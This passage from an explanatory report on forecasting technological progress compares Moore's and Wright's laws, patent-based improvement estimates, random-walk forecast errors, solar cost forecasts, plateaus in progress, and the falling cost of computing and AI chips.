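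Software also has almost no measured rates, so we can't check whether centrality and improvement are related in the same way there. The relationship could easily differ. For example, if software companies cite one another's recent patents more heavily than engine makers do, software patents would have high centrality whether or not the products improved quickly. The published version of the study gives a top rate of 216% instead of 228.8%, and for a different domain, a system for exchanging information across several channels. This change in the top domain is another reason not to rely on the exact ranking.

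The estimates can't show whether a software domain improves at 0.5 a year or at 2, but their ordering of broad fields is more believable. The measured rates also put communications and chips far ahead of engines and motors, so software may well improve faster than most physical technologies.

### Changes in patenting

Hybrid corn is a good test case because farmers and state agencies record yields directly. Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017), in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, found that yields improved at a rate of 0.012 to 0.024 a year. When they applied two of the group's patent formulas, the only estimate that matched was 0.015, from patents filed before 2008, when corn breeders' patenting practices changed. The later centrality estimate for corn, 0.048, is two to four times the measured rates, even though corn was by then one of the 30 domains in the regression.

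The same problem could affect any patent estimate, because companies can change what they patent, and how they cite earlier patents, without any change in how fast their products improve. They can also keep inventions secret. The problem was noticed in corn because there were yields to compare with, but a similar change would go unnoticed in most of the 1,757 domains.

The patents also end in 2015, when the main public source of patent data stopped reporting US classes. Researchers can't extend the estimates by rerunning the same procedure, because newer patents lack one of the two sets of classes it overlaps. Benson and Magee found that their two best patent measures would have worked about as well up to 12 years earlier, which suggests that the rates are fairly stable. But that finding comes from the 28 measured domains, which include no software.

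### Is there an estimate for AI?

Artificial intelligence has its own US patent class, number 706. Singh and colleagues published estimates for the 50 largest domains, the 20 fastest and the 20 slowest, and class 706 is in none of these lists. Its estimated rate must therefore be below 142.1%, but this is a loose limit, since a log rate of 1.42 means a fourfold improvement each year. Even an exact figure would describe AI before 2015, and researchers introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, in 2017.

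Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024), in *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, applied the centrality method to branches of AI because they thought there was no precise way to measure and compare the performance of AI methods. For the same reason, they had no measured rates to check their estimates against, so their study can't validate the method.

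Magee co-authored all the tests described here, and there seems to be no independent one. He and his colleagues also have a financial interest in the method. They founded a company, TechNext, to develop it and have applied for a patent. Other researchers could check the estimates, because Triulzi and Magee have published their performance records and centrality scores for 5.3 million patents. The most useful check would be to measure how fast products actually improved in software domains with high estimates.

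## Does improvement follow the calendar or cumulative production?

The Santa Fe and MIT researchers both express improvement as a rate per year, which makes sense if technologies improve with time. If improvement instead follows cumulative production, as Wright's law holds, the yearly rate depends on how fast production grows and will fall when that growth slows. Most historical records fit both explanations about equally well, because production of most technologies has grown at a steady pace. The best evidence from a period when production didn't grow steadily suggests that time and production each account for about half of the improvement.

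The difference matters to governments that subsidise young technologies. Under the generalised Moore's law, cost depends only on the date, so a subsidy can't make it fall faster. Under Wright's law, buying more solar panels makes them cheaper. The difference also matters for AI chips, whose production depends on how fast AI companies' spending grows.

### The 2013 contest

Nagy and colleagues tested six laws on their 62 technologies:

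| Law | What unit cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier |
| Goddard | Annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

Goddard's law attributes falling costs purely to economies of scale, meaning that larger operations make each unit more cheaply.

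The researchers compared the laws by hindcasting. For each technology and each past year, they fitted every law to the earlier data only and forecast the later costs. They scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Errors grew slightly faster with the forecast horizon under Moore's law, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Goddard's law did significantly worse at short horizons, which suggests that manufacturers learn in ways that their current scale of production doesn't capture. It wasn't far behind overall, so scale probably matters too.

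The formulas with two variables did worse at forecasting. Nagy and colleagues attribute the Sinclair formula's long-range errors to its extra parameter, which lets it fit the noise in past data. Nordhaus's formula fitted past costs well, but its forecasting errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

Wright's law performed best, but only by a small margin, since forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. The hindcast also used actual production figures, which a real forecaster would not have had. Someone using Wright's law in 1980 would have had to guess how many transistors manufacturers would make by 1990. Lafond and colleagues point out that Wright's forecasts should in principle be better for this reason.

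### Sahal's identity

Nagy and colleagues explain the near tie with an identity that Devendra Sahal published in 1979. Suppose that cost follows the generalised Moore's law, *cost = B × e^(−mt)*, while cumulative production grows at a log rate *g*:

*x = A × e^(gt)*

*A* is cumulative production at the start. Rearranging gives *t* = ln(*x*/*A*)/*g*, and putting this into the formula for cost gives:

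*cost = B × (x/A)^(−m/g)*

If a technology's cost falls exponentially at rate *m* while its cumulative production grows exponentially at rate *g*, its cost follows Wright's law with an exponent *w* = *m*/*g*. The logarithm of cost will therefore form a straight line when plotted against either time or the logarithm of cumulative production, whichever of the two causes the decline.

For example, if cost falls at 0.10 a year while cumulative production grows at 0.30, then *w* is 0.33 and each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by about 21%, which is the learning rate. If cumulative production keeps growing at 0.30, both laws predict that cost in ten years will be 37% of today's level.

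If production growth drops to 0.10 a year, the two laws give different forecasts for cost after ten years. Moore's law still gives 37% of today's level. Under Wright's law, cost falls at only 0.33 × 0.10 = 0.033 a year, which gives 72%.

That is a severe slowdown, since manufacturers would have to cut their annual output to about a third. If they held output constant instead, cumulative production would still quadruple in ten years, and under Wright's law, cost would fall to 63% of its starting level.

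Lafond and colleagues estimated these quantities for 51 technologies. The table shows eight of them, with *m*/*g* and the learning rates calculated from their figures.

| Technology | Fall in cost (*m*) | Growth of cumulative production (*g*) | *m*/*g* | Fitted *w* | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 47% |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |
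| DRAM | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 38% |
| Laser diodes | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 17% |
| Solar modules | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Wind turbines | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 5% |
| Beer | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 15% |
| Milk | 0.02 | 0.007 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 83% |

The fitted exponents are mostly close to *m*/*g*, as the identity requires. The fit is worst for laser diodes and wind turbines, whose production growth fluctuated the most in the set.

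Technologies rank very differently by learning rate than by yearly rate of improvement. Laser diodes improved more than twice as fast as solar modules despite a lower learning rate, because their production grew much faster. Milk's learning rate of 83% is higher than that of transistors, but its cumulative production grows 0.7% a year, so it takes about a century to double. The milk record covers 78 years, so the 83% is extrapolated beyond the data.

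Cumulative production also grew fastest in computing hardware, at 0.58 a year or more for all four technologies, compared with at most 0.41 for the other 47. Under Wright's law, this faster growth would explain much of the gap in improvement rates between fast and slow technologies. But the faster growth could equally be a result of that gap, since people buy more of a product that is rapidly getting cheaper.

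### Why better forecasting tests didn't help

Cumulative production is a running total, so it stays smooth even when annual production fluctuates. Lafond and colleagues derived that if annual production grows at 0.10 a year on average, the growth of cumulative production fluctuates less than a quarter as much as that of annual production. When cumulative production grows smoothly and exponentially, it is nearly impossible to distinguish from a time trend.

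To estimate how much manufacturers had produced before each record began, they also assumed that production had always grown at its average rate. This probably makes the production histories look more exponential than they were.

Lafond and colleagues then ran their own hindcasts, fitting each law to six years of data and forecasting up to 20 years ahead. They forecast a range of likely costs, which let them check whether errors were as large as each technology's past fluctuations implied. The errors were broadly consistent with Wright's law, but this test couldn't rule out that production has no effect. When Moore's law overestimated a cost, Wright's law usually did too, and by a similar amount. Wright's law did slightly better at the longest horizons, but there were few forecasts to judge by.

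If solar module production keeps growing at its past pace, Moore's law gives a yearly fall in log cost of 0.1213 and Wright's law gives 0.1209.

Studies disagree on this question. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 test by Alberth that found Wright's law far better than a time trend. Alberth made forecasts over one to six doublings of cumulative production rather than over a number of years, which may explain some of the disagreement. Nagy and colleagues also expected Moore's law to do worse over long periods, because it assumes a constant yearly rate of improvement, while information technologies have improved at an accelerating rate over many decades.

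### Nordhaus's critique

Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, criticised the use of learning curves to let technology respond to economic conditions in energy and climate models. He argued that a learning curve mixes up two effects, since production may lower cost but lower cost also raises demand and therefore production.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out his model in a simple form. Cost falls at a rate *a* that has nothing to do with production, plus *b* times the growth of cumulative production. Demand grows at a rate *d* on its own, plus *ε* times the fall in cost. When everything grows steadily:

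*m = a + b × g*

*g = d + ε × m*

The true learning exponent is *b*, but someone who fits Wright's law to the data will measure *m*/*g*, which works out as:

*w = (a + bd) / (d + aε)*

The two are equal only if *a* is zero, meaning that nothing except production lowers cost.

Suppose there is no learning, so *b* is zero. Let cost fall at 0.10 a year for other reasons, let demand grow at 0.20 a year on its own, and let each 1% fall in cost raise demand by 1%. Production then grows at 0.30 a year, and the measured learning rate is 21%, as in the earlier example. A government that subsidised this technology would expect each extra doubling of production to cut cost by 21%, but the extra production would not reduce cost at all.

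Regressions that include both time and cumulative production usually cannot separate their effects, because the two rise together. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer report that when Nordhaus added a time trend, some of his estimates of learning changed by more than a factor of ten, and many were implausible. The failure of his combined formula in 2013 is therefore poor evidence against the idea that time and production both matter.

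### The Second World War

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer chose American military production during the Second World War to separate the effects of time and cumulative production. The armed forces bought what the battlefield required, so falling prices had little effect on how much they ordered. Orders also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, which made the two effects easier to tell apart than if production had grown steadily.

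Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling throughout. This fits Wright's law, since cumulative production was still rising, but not the idea that costs fall only because operations get larger.

The researchers used three datasets and estimated the effects of time and cumulative production together:

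| What they measured | Coverage | Learning rate | Share of the decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost | 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7 branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) concluded, as its pre-journal version had, that time and experience contributed about equally to improvement. Current output made almost no difference once time and experience were accounted for. The learning rates here are calculated from the study's estimated exponents.

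Nordhaus's worry was also justified. For the 523 products, leaving out the time trend raises the estimated learning rate from 3.7% to 6.6%.

The equal split is a rough average, and products differed a lot in how strongly their costs responded to production. The contract price result is fragile. The effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own time trend, although the estimates then become too imprecise to rule out the original effect. The researchers also had to estimate each product's prewar output, and other plausible assumptions about it often give time a larger share, up to about 70%.

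The labour data have another problem. The time trend alone lowers hours per unit at a log rate of about 0.26 a year, more than twice the rate at which solar modules got cheaper. A trend that fast probably includes the effect of new machinery, which saves labour but costs money. The researchers also had no product-level data on research spending, and think this omission could exaggerate the effects of both time and experience.

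It is also unclear how well the result applies to modern technologies. Wartime factories mostly produced large numbers of a fixed design over a few years, while chips and solar panels have gone through many designs over decades.

Still, an equal split is a more reasonable starting point than either law alone. In the earlier example, half of the 0.10 yearly fall in cost would come from time and half from production. If production growth dropped from 0.30 to 0.10, cost would fall at about 0.067 a year and reach 51% of today's level after ten years, compared with 37% under Moore's law and 72% under Wright's law.

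### Evidence for time over effort

Christopher Magee's group found more support for Moore's law, with performance closely following time in all 28 domains it studied. When the group used patents as a measure of effort instead, fewer than half of the domains had a comparably good fit. Where the number of patents didn't grow exponentially, performance still improved exponentially, and Sahal's identity gave poor estimates.

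This test is useful because it includes uneven growth in effort, which production records usually lack. But patents are a poor substitute for production, because a company can make millions of units without patenting anything, and patenting habits can change, as they did among corn breeders. The result is therefore better evidence against using patent counts to measure effort than against Wright's law.

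Magee and colleagues suggest that Moore's law better describes long-term improvement across many designs, while experience curves may be more relevant to a single design in one factory. The wartime results are compatible with this, since experience had its largest estimated effect in the labour data, which mostly follow one aircraft model in one plant.

Funk and Magee (2015) studied technologies that improved rapidly before anyone produced them commercially. Wright's law can't easily explain those gains, because there was hardly any production to learn from. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer accept that progress at this stage comes mostly from other sources, but production experience may still contribute once a product is on sale.

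Research and production are also hard to separate after that point. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe a study of a chemical company by Sinclair and colleagues (2000), which found that production and cost were most closely linked for products that had their own research projects. A company has more reason to research cheaper ways of making something if it expects to make a lot of it. In that case, higher demand would still lower costs, but through research rather than production experience.

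### What happens when solar growth slows?

Solar power may soon provide the slowdown in production growth that the older records lack. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth in deployment has to slow before then.

They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if solar costs keep following Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible scenarios for slower deployment. They use Moore's law for their main forecast because it is simpler, and say that the best method remains an open question.

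Baumgärtner and Farmer's wind data are a problem for both laws, because some costs fell with neither time nor production. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980. The other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, haven't fallen in almost three decades, even though wind capacity has grown roughly exponentially. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that larger turbines are harder to install, which cancels out whatever the installers learn.

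As turbines get cheaper, the costs that aren't falling make up more of the total, so wind power is forecast to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. The forecast has no such floor for solar, because the cost of panels and the other costs of building a solar farm have both fallen by about 12% a year since 1990.

Baumgärtner and Farmer didn't test the two laws against each other on global solar and wind costs, because a test on two short records would be meaningless. They also consider the difference between $8 and $12 to $15 small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts, so even the price of solar power in 2050 may not show which law is right.

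## How far ahead can an improvement rate be trusted?

Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors grow predictably with the forecast horizon. For a technology that improves as fast as computing hardware, a five-year forecast can easily be wrong by a factor of four or five, and a ten-year forecast by a factor of ten. These figures assume that the underlying rate stays the same, but some technologies' rates have changed abruptly.

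### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it falls by the technology's log rate, *m*, and also moves up or down by a random shock:

*log cost this year = log cost last year − m + shock*

The shocks follow a normal distribution, and their standard deviation is the technology's volatility, *K*. The shocks accumulate because each year starts from where the last one ended. If a shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive than expected this year, the forecast for every later year rises by 20%.

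Someone who fits a straight line to log cost assumes instead that cost will return to the line after a bad year. Nagy and colleagues made their 2013 forecasts this way. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

Under the random walk, the expected squared error in log cost is:

*K² × (h + h²/N)*

Here *h* is the number of years ahead, and *N* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the rate. The first term, *h*, comes from future shocks. The second, *h²/N*, comes from uncertainty about the rate, since the effect of a small mistake in the yearly rate accumulates with every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record, and in longer forecasts uncertainty about the rate causes more error than the shocks do.

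Suppose a technology has a log rate of 0.50, about the same as the transistor's, estimated from five yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line between speed and volatility gives it a volatility of 0.02 + 0.76 × 0.50 = 0.40. Over five years its log cost should fall by 2.5, so the central forecast is a 12-fold fall. The expected squared error is 0.40² × (5 + 25/5) = 1.6, so the standard error is 1.26 in log cost, or a factor of about e^1.26 = 3.5 either way. The cost could plausibly fall by anything from 3.4-fold to 43-fold.

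Even that range is too narrow, because good and bad years tend to cluster. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's shock include a fraction of the previous year's disturbance. With their chosen fraction, 0.63, one standard error in the example grows from a factor of 3.5 to 5.

The next table applies the same correction at other horizons. It also shows how much a longer record helps.

| Years ahead | Central forecast of the fall in cost | One standard error, from 5 yearly changes | One standard error, from 15 yearly changes |
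|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | × or ÷ 1.5 | × or ÷ 1.5 |
| 5 | 12-fold | × or ÷ 5 | × or ÷ 3.9 |
| 10 | 150-fold | × or ÷ 17 | × or ÷ 9 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | × or ÷ 190 | × or ÷ 40 |

Forecasts for slow technologies have much smaller errors. With a log rate of 0.05 and five yearly changes, the central forecast is a 22% fall over five years, and one standard error is a factor of only 1.2 before the correction for clustering. But that error is about 70% of the expected fall in log cost, compared with about 50% for the fast technology. A forecaster can therefore predict a slow technology's cost more precisely, but is less sure that it will get cheaper at all.

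### Testing the model on the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting. For every six-year stretch of each record, they estimated the rate and volatility from the five yearly changes and forecast the following years. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies at horizons of up to 20 years. They divided each error by the technology's recent volatility so that they could pool errors for technologies as different as transistors and beer.

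The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the version without clustering predicted. Farmer and Lafond chose the clustering value of 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the actual ones. When they estimated clustering directly from the cost records, the average was only about 0.25, which didn't fit the distribution of errors. Clustering may therefore not explain all of the excess error. Some of it could come from changes in the underlying rates, which the model leaves out. Farmer and Lafond say their records are too short to show whether the model is correctly specified.

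Farmer and Lafond found no statistically significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, technologies tended to improve somewhat more slowly than forecast, though few records are long enough to test this.

The hindcasts may also overstate the method's accuracy, because they leave out the 13 technologies that failed the test for improvement. A forecaster in the past might have extrapolated an early fall in the cost of a technology that later became more expensive.

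The hindcasts support using as much history as possible. When Farmer and Lafond raised the number of past yearly changes behind each forecast from 4 to 16, errors shrank by about as much as expected if each technology's rate were constant. If rates had often shifted, older data would have made the forecasts worse. This is a reason to distrust forecasts based only on a technology's most recent and fastest years.

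Lafond and colleagues later made a version of the model for Wright's law, whose errors also depend on how fast production grows.

### Solar forecasts and what happened

Solar power provides a better test than hindcasting, because researchers published forecasts for it before the outcome was known.

In 2013, Nagy and colleagues used data from 1977 to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The ranges show the typical size of the error, not a 95% interval.

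Global figures mostly cover large solar farms, which Nagy and colleagues said produce electricity at about two-thirds the cost of home systems. Their forecast therefore implies about 2.6 cents for large farms in 2024. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the actual global average that year at 4.3 cents, according to *IRENA*, an article in the solar trade publication PV Tech. That is about 1.7 times the forecast, partly because of inflation, and well within the expected error, which by 2024 was almost a factor of three either way.

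The actual cost also depends on how researchers average it. Baumgärtner and Farmer give a mean of 9.7 cents for 2022 when every country counts equally. The agency's average gives more weight to countries that build a lot of solar power, which tend to build it cheaply.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules is easier to check. They started from a price of $0.82 per watt in 2013 and a log rate of 0.10, which gave a central forecast for 2025 of about $0.25 in 2013 dollars, with a 95% interval of roughly $0.05 to $1.30. The price at the end of 2025 was about $0.09, according to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026), which reports on an annual survey of the solar industry. That is a little under $0.07 in 2013 dollars.

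The price was therefore just inside the interval. Under the model, a price that low had about a one in twenty chance. Modules got cheaper at a log rate of about 0.21 from 2013 to 2025, twice the rate that Farmer and Lafond extrapolated, and reached a price that the central forecast put in the late 2030s.

Some of this fall may not last. PV Tech attributes the steep price drops of 2023 and 2024 to overcapacity and intense competition, so sellers' margins probably fell along with their costs. Prices then rose by about $0.01 during 2025, as reforms in China's energy market led to a freeze on new factories. According to TaiyangNews (2026), module prices in mid-2026 were still up by single-digit percentages since the start of the year, while polysilicon and wafers, the materials modules are made from, had become at least 24% cheaper.

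The result also depends on the market. Modules assembled in the United States, where import tariffs keep prices up, sold for about $0.30 per watt in July 2026. That is about $0.22 in 2013 dollars, almost exactly Farmer and Lafond's central forecast for 2026. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins two older series to European prices from 2010 onwards, so it doesn't perfectly match Farmer and Lafond's data either.

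Module prices fell more than forecast and the cost of solar electricity fell less than forecast, partly because modules are now a small share of the cost of a solar farm. In Baumgärtner and Farmer's data for 2023, other construction costs were up to 3.5 times the cost of the modules. PV Tech reported that the energy research firm BloombergNEF found a 6% rise in the cost of solar electricity between 2024 and 2025. As with module prices, one bad year is little evidence that the trend has ended.

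Baumgärtner and Farmer say actual renewable costs have typically been within the method's 95% intervals. Farmer helped develop the method, so this isn't an independent assessment. A few energy technologies are also too small a sample to establish whether the intervals are the right width.

Extrapolation has still done better than most expert projections of solar costs. pv magazine describes a study that found about half of the published projections for 2050 were no lower than prices at the time. Farmer and Lafond note that experts also underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three for several decades.

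### When a fast rate ends

DNA sequencing shows how misleading a short, fast record can be. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a genome cost roughly $5,000 in 2013 and $500 in 2022. After inflation, the cost fell at a log rate of a little under 0.3, compared with 0.84 from 2001 to 2013, so progress seems to have returned to about its pace before the steep fall.

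Extending the rate of 0.84 from 2013 would have given a forecast cost of less than $3 in 2022. Farmer and Lafond's formula would not have ruled out the actual cost, because one standard error at that horizon is a factor of about 80 either way. A range that wide is almost useless for planning, even if it accurately reflects the uncertainty.

Sequencing slowed down but kept improving, while progress in some other technologies stopped altogether. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) collects 11 long records, including tractor fuel efficiency, land speed and bridge spans. These records contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21. Two of the plateaus, both for particle accelerators, were sharp slowdowns rather than complete stops.

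The most dramatic example is the brightness record for artificial light. Lasers raised it by a factor of ten billion in 16 years, a log rate of about 1.4 per year, and then it didn't change for 19 years. Tractor fuel efficiency stopped improving in 1940 and still hadn't improved by 1970, when the data end.

These records contain about 460 years of progress and 18 interruptions, or about one interruption every 25 years. If interruptions are equally likely at any time, a technology that is now progressing has about a one in three chance of reaching a plateau within ten years.

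That estimate is rough, and probably too high for the cost of a mass-produced good. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye and took many of its records from an earlier project on sudden jumps in technology, which may have favoured technologies with uneven histories. Most of the records are also for extremes, such as the greatest altitude a person has reached, which can stand for decades because nobody is paying to beat them. Companies are under more constant pressure to lower the price of a product they sell every day.

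Still, the Santa Fe records may be too short to capture many plateaus. A typical record covers 16 years, which is shorter than the average period of progress in AI Impacts' collection. It could easily fall entirely within one such period, and hindcasts on it would then include no plateau.

AI Impacts suggests several causes of changes in improvement rates, including physical limits, regulation, and shifts in research spending, such as those during the Second World War. Another is that engineers run out of ways to improve a basic design, and progress resumes only when a new design replaces it. A forecaster who knows which of these applies may be able to anticipate a plateau, but it is hard to predict one from the cost record alone.

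Some forecasters deal with plateaus by fitting an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. It is hard to predict when the levelling-off will come, because the early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) compared S-curves with ARIMA models, a family that includes the random walk with drift. The two were about equally accurate for most technologies, and S-curves were worse for a few emerging ones. The study measured technologies by the number of scholarly works about them rather than by cost, so it is only indirect evidence about cost forecasts.

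### When improvement speeds up

In computing, by contrast, improvement has sped up. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied six measures of progress in storing, sending and processing information, three of them adjusted for cost. Five of the six records go back to the nineteenth century. They used only the best performance achieved up to each date. The doubling time became shorter in all six cases, whereas exponential growth would have kept it constant, and the difference was statistically significant.

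It is unclear from the historical data which kind of acceleration occurred. One curve that fits the data reaches infinity at a finite date, which is physically impossible, so growth would have to stop following it before that date. Two exponential periods, the second faster than the first, fit about as well, and so does a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. The curves nearly coincide over the historical data but diverge enormously within a few decades afterwards, so a good fit to the past is little help in choosing between them.

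The acceleration seems to conflict with Farmer and Lafond's finding that long-range forecasts tend to be slightly too optimistic. The results probably differ because most Santa Fe records cover a single product over a few decades, while the 2011 records cover a function, such as calculation, across very different machines, from mechanical calculators and vacuum tubes to transistors and integrated circuits. Improvement in each kind of machine may slow as it matures, while improvement in calculation as a whole accelerates because a better kind takes over.

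If so, a forecaster needs to decide whether to extrapolate the function or the product. Extrapolating the function assumes that a successor to the current product will arrive in time, as it repeatedly has in computing. That is reasonable over many decades, but a gap of five or ten years between designs, which would barely show on a chart covering a century, would make a ten-year forecast badly wrong.

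The acceleration is also slow enough that it matters little over short periods. Farmer and Lafond suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation for up to about 50 years. Nagy and colleagues doubt that the acceleration can continue, because of physical limits and the cost of chip factories, which by one estimate was doubling every three years.

### How often does a fast rate last a decade?

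At first sight, an improvement rate can almost always be trusted. The records for the five fast technologies in the Santa Fe database cover 13 to 38 years, and those for Magee and colleagues' fastest domains range from 14 years for optical data transmission to 48 for memory chips.

But researchers chose these records because they were long. A technology that improved rapidly for four years and then stalled would rarely get into either collection, or would appear there with a modest average rate. Long averages can also hide short bursts, as with DNA sequencing. A better test would start from every technology that had just improved quickly for five years and count how many kept up that pace for the next ten. Farmer and Lafond's published results don't show this because they pool fast and slow technologies.

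Their model gives an estimate for the technology with a log rate of 0.50 and a volatility of 0.40. If the rate comes from five yearly changes, there is about a one in five chance that the technology will improve at less than half that rate over the next decade. With 15 yearly changes, the chance is about one in eight.

These chances are lower than the one in three from AI Impacts' collection, even though a plateau is a more severe failure than a halving of the rate. The model doesn't allow for plateaus, and all 53 technologies it is based on improved over their whole records, so its estimates are probably too low. The AI Impacts figure is probably too high for products with large markets. For a fast technology with 15 years of data, a reasonable estimate might be about one in five, or higher if engineers can already see a limit to its current design.

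## How fast do the physical inputs to AI get cheaper?

The price of a given amount of computation on AI chips has lately fallen at a log rate of about 0.40 a year. That is faster than most technologies improve, but slower than computers improved in most decades since the Second World War. Electricity, buildings and power equipment improve much more slowly, if at all. They slow the fall in the cost of computation less than this suggests, because each megawatt of power supports more computation every year.

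### Computing since 1850

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compiled prices and speeds for 253 devices, from mechanical adding machines to desktop PCs. He measured speed relative to a person working by hand, who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. He rated early machines by how fast they could add and recent ones by how fast they ran standard sets of programs. By this measure, the cost of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, with nearly all of the decline after 1944.

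| Period | What got cheaper | Log rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Calculating by hand or machine | 0.01 |
| 1945–1955 | Computers | 0.45 |
| 1955–1965 | Computers | 0.43 |
| 1965–1975 | Computers | 0.36 |
| 1975–1985 | Computers | 0.22 |
| 1985–1995 | Computers | 0.74 |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 0.61 |
| 2000–2005 | General-purpose processors (CPUs) | 0.45 |
| 2005–2015 | CPUs | 0.21 |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs | 0.03 |
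| 2006–2015 | Graphics processors (GPUs) | 0.33 |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs | 0.19 |

The last five rows come from *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), which extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 using the price of the processor rather than the whole computer. The paper gives rates in base-10 logarithms, written as percentages, so its 8.1% a year for GPUs after 2015 is a natural log rate of 0.19, or a fall in cost of 17% a year.

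The measured rate depends as much on the choice of index as on the decade. The official US price index for computers fell at about 0.2 a year relative to other prices between 1969 and 2004, while Nordhaus found a rate of 0.51 for almost the same period. He gives two main reasons for the difference. The official index tracks the prices of a computer's parts instead of the cost of completing a task, and computers increasingly do things other than compute.

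CPU progress slowed partly because of heat. Until about 2004, engineers could shrink transistors and fit more of them on a chip without the chip drawing more power. When that stopped working, clock speeds stalled, and manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip instead. Extra cores help with many small jobs at once, but not necessarily with a single long one. After 2015, the cost of running many tasks still fell at about 0.1 a year, while one of the tests of single-task speed became more expensive to run. The 0.03 in the table is the average across four tests, including that one.

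GPUs avoid much of this problem because graphics and AI both split easily into many small calculations. Their slowdown after 2015 may also partly reflect how Coyle and Hampton measured them. They used 32-bit figures because they thought trends were similar across number formats, but from about 2016 manufacturers began adding support for faster, less precise arithmetic, which those figures leave out.

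### What a dollar of AI chips buys

Epoch AI's estimated log rate of 0.40 a year for AI chips covers 24 chips over the 12 quarters from 2023 through 2025. The 90% confidence interval is 0.31 to 0.51, or 36% to 66% a year.

That interval doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of method. The average dollar bought about 2.5 times as much performance at the end of the period as at the beginning, so Farmer and Lafond's method, which uses only the first and last observations, would give 0.33 instead of 0.40. Most of the gain came from a single change of chip generation, so it is weak evidence for a steady trend.

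Existing chips get cheaper quite slowly. Nvidia's H100, the best-selling AI chip of 2023 and 2024, cost about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, its performance per dollar rose about 8% a year, so most of the improvement in AI chips' performance per dollar came from new designs. The GB300, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia began selling in volume in 2025, gives 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. Amazon's Trainium2 gives 4.4 times as much and Google's TPU v6e 5.9 times, but the advantage of these two would probably be smaller for outside customers, because their prices here leave out the designer's margin.

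A longer comparison gives the same rate. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Over nine years, that is a log rate of 0.40 per year.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that leading AI chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, a log rate of 0.26. The newer estimate of 0.40 is weak evidence of acceleration, because it weights chips by spending and its confidence interval almost reaches the older figure.

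### The one-off gain from less precise numbers

A chip can do more calculations per second if each number takes up fewer bits. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) separates this gain from the underlying trend in 47 AI chips released since 2010. At a fixed 32-bit precision, operations per second doubled every 2.3 years (a log rate of 0.30), and operations per dollar doubled every 2.1 years (a log rate of 0.33, with a 90% interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.43).

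Manufacturers also added tensor cores, which are circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in a neural network. On average, tensor cores were about 5 times as fast as a chip's ordinary 32-bit circuits at a similar or slightly lower precision, 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, 13 times with 8-bit numbers, and 18 times with 4-bit numbers. The specialised circuits therefore gave the largest gain, and each later reduction in precision added a factor of only 1.4 to 1.6. These factors are approximate because not every chip supports every format.

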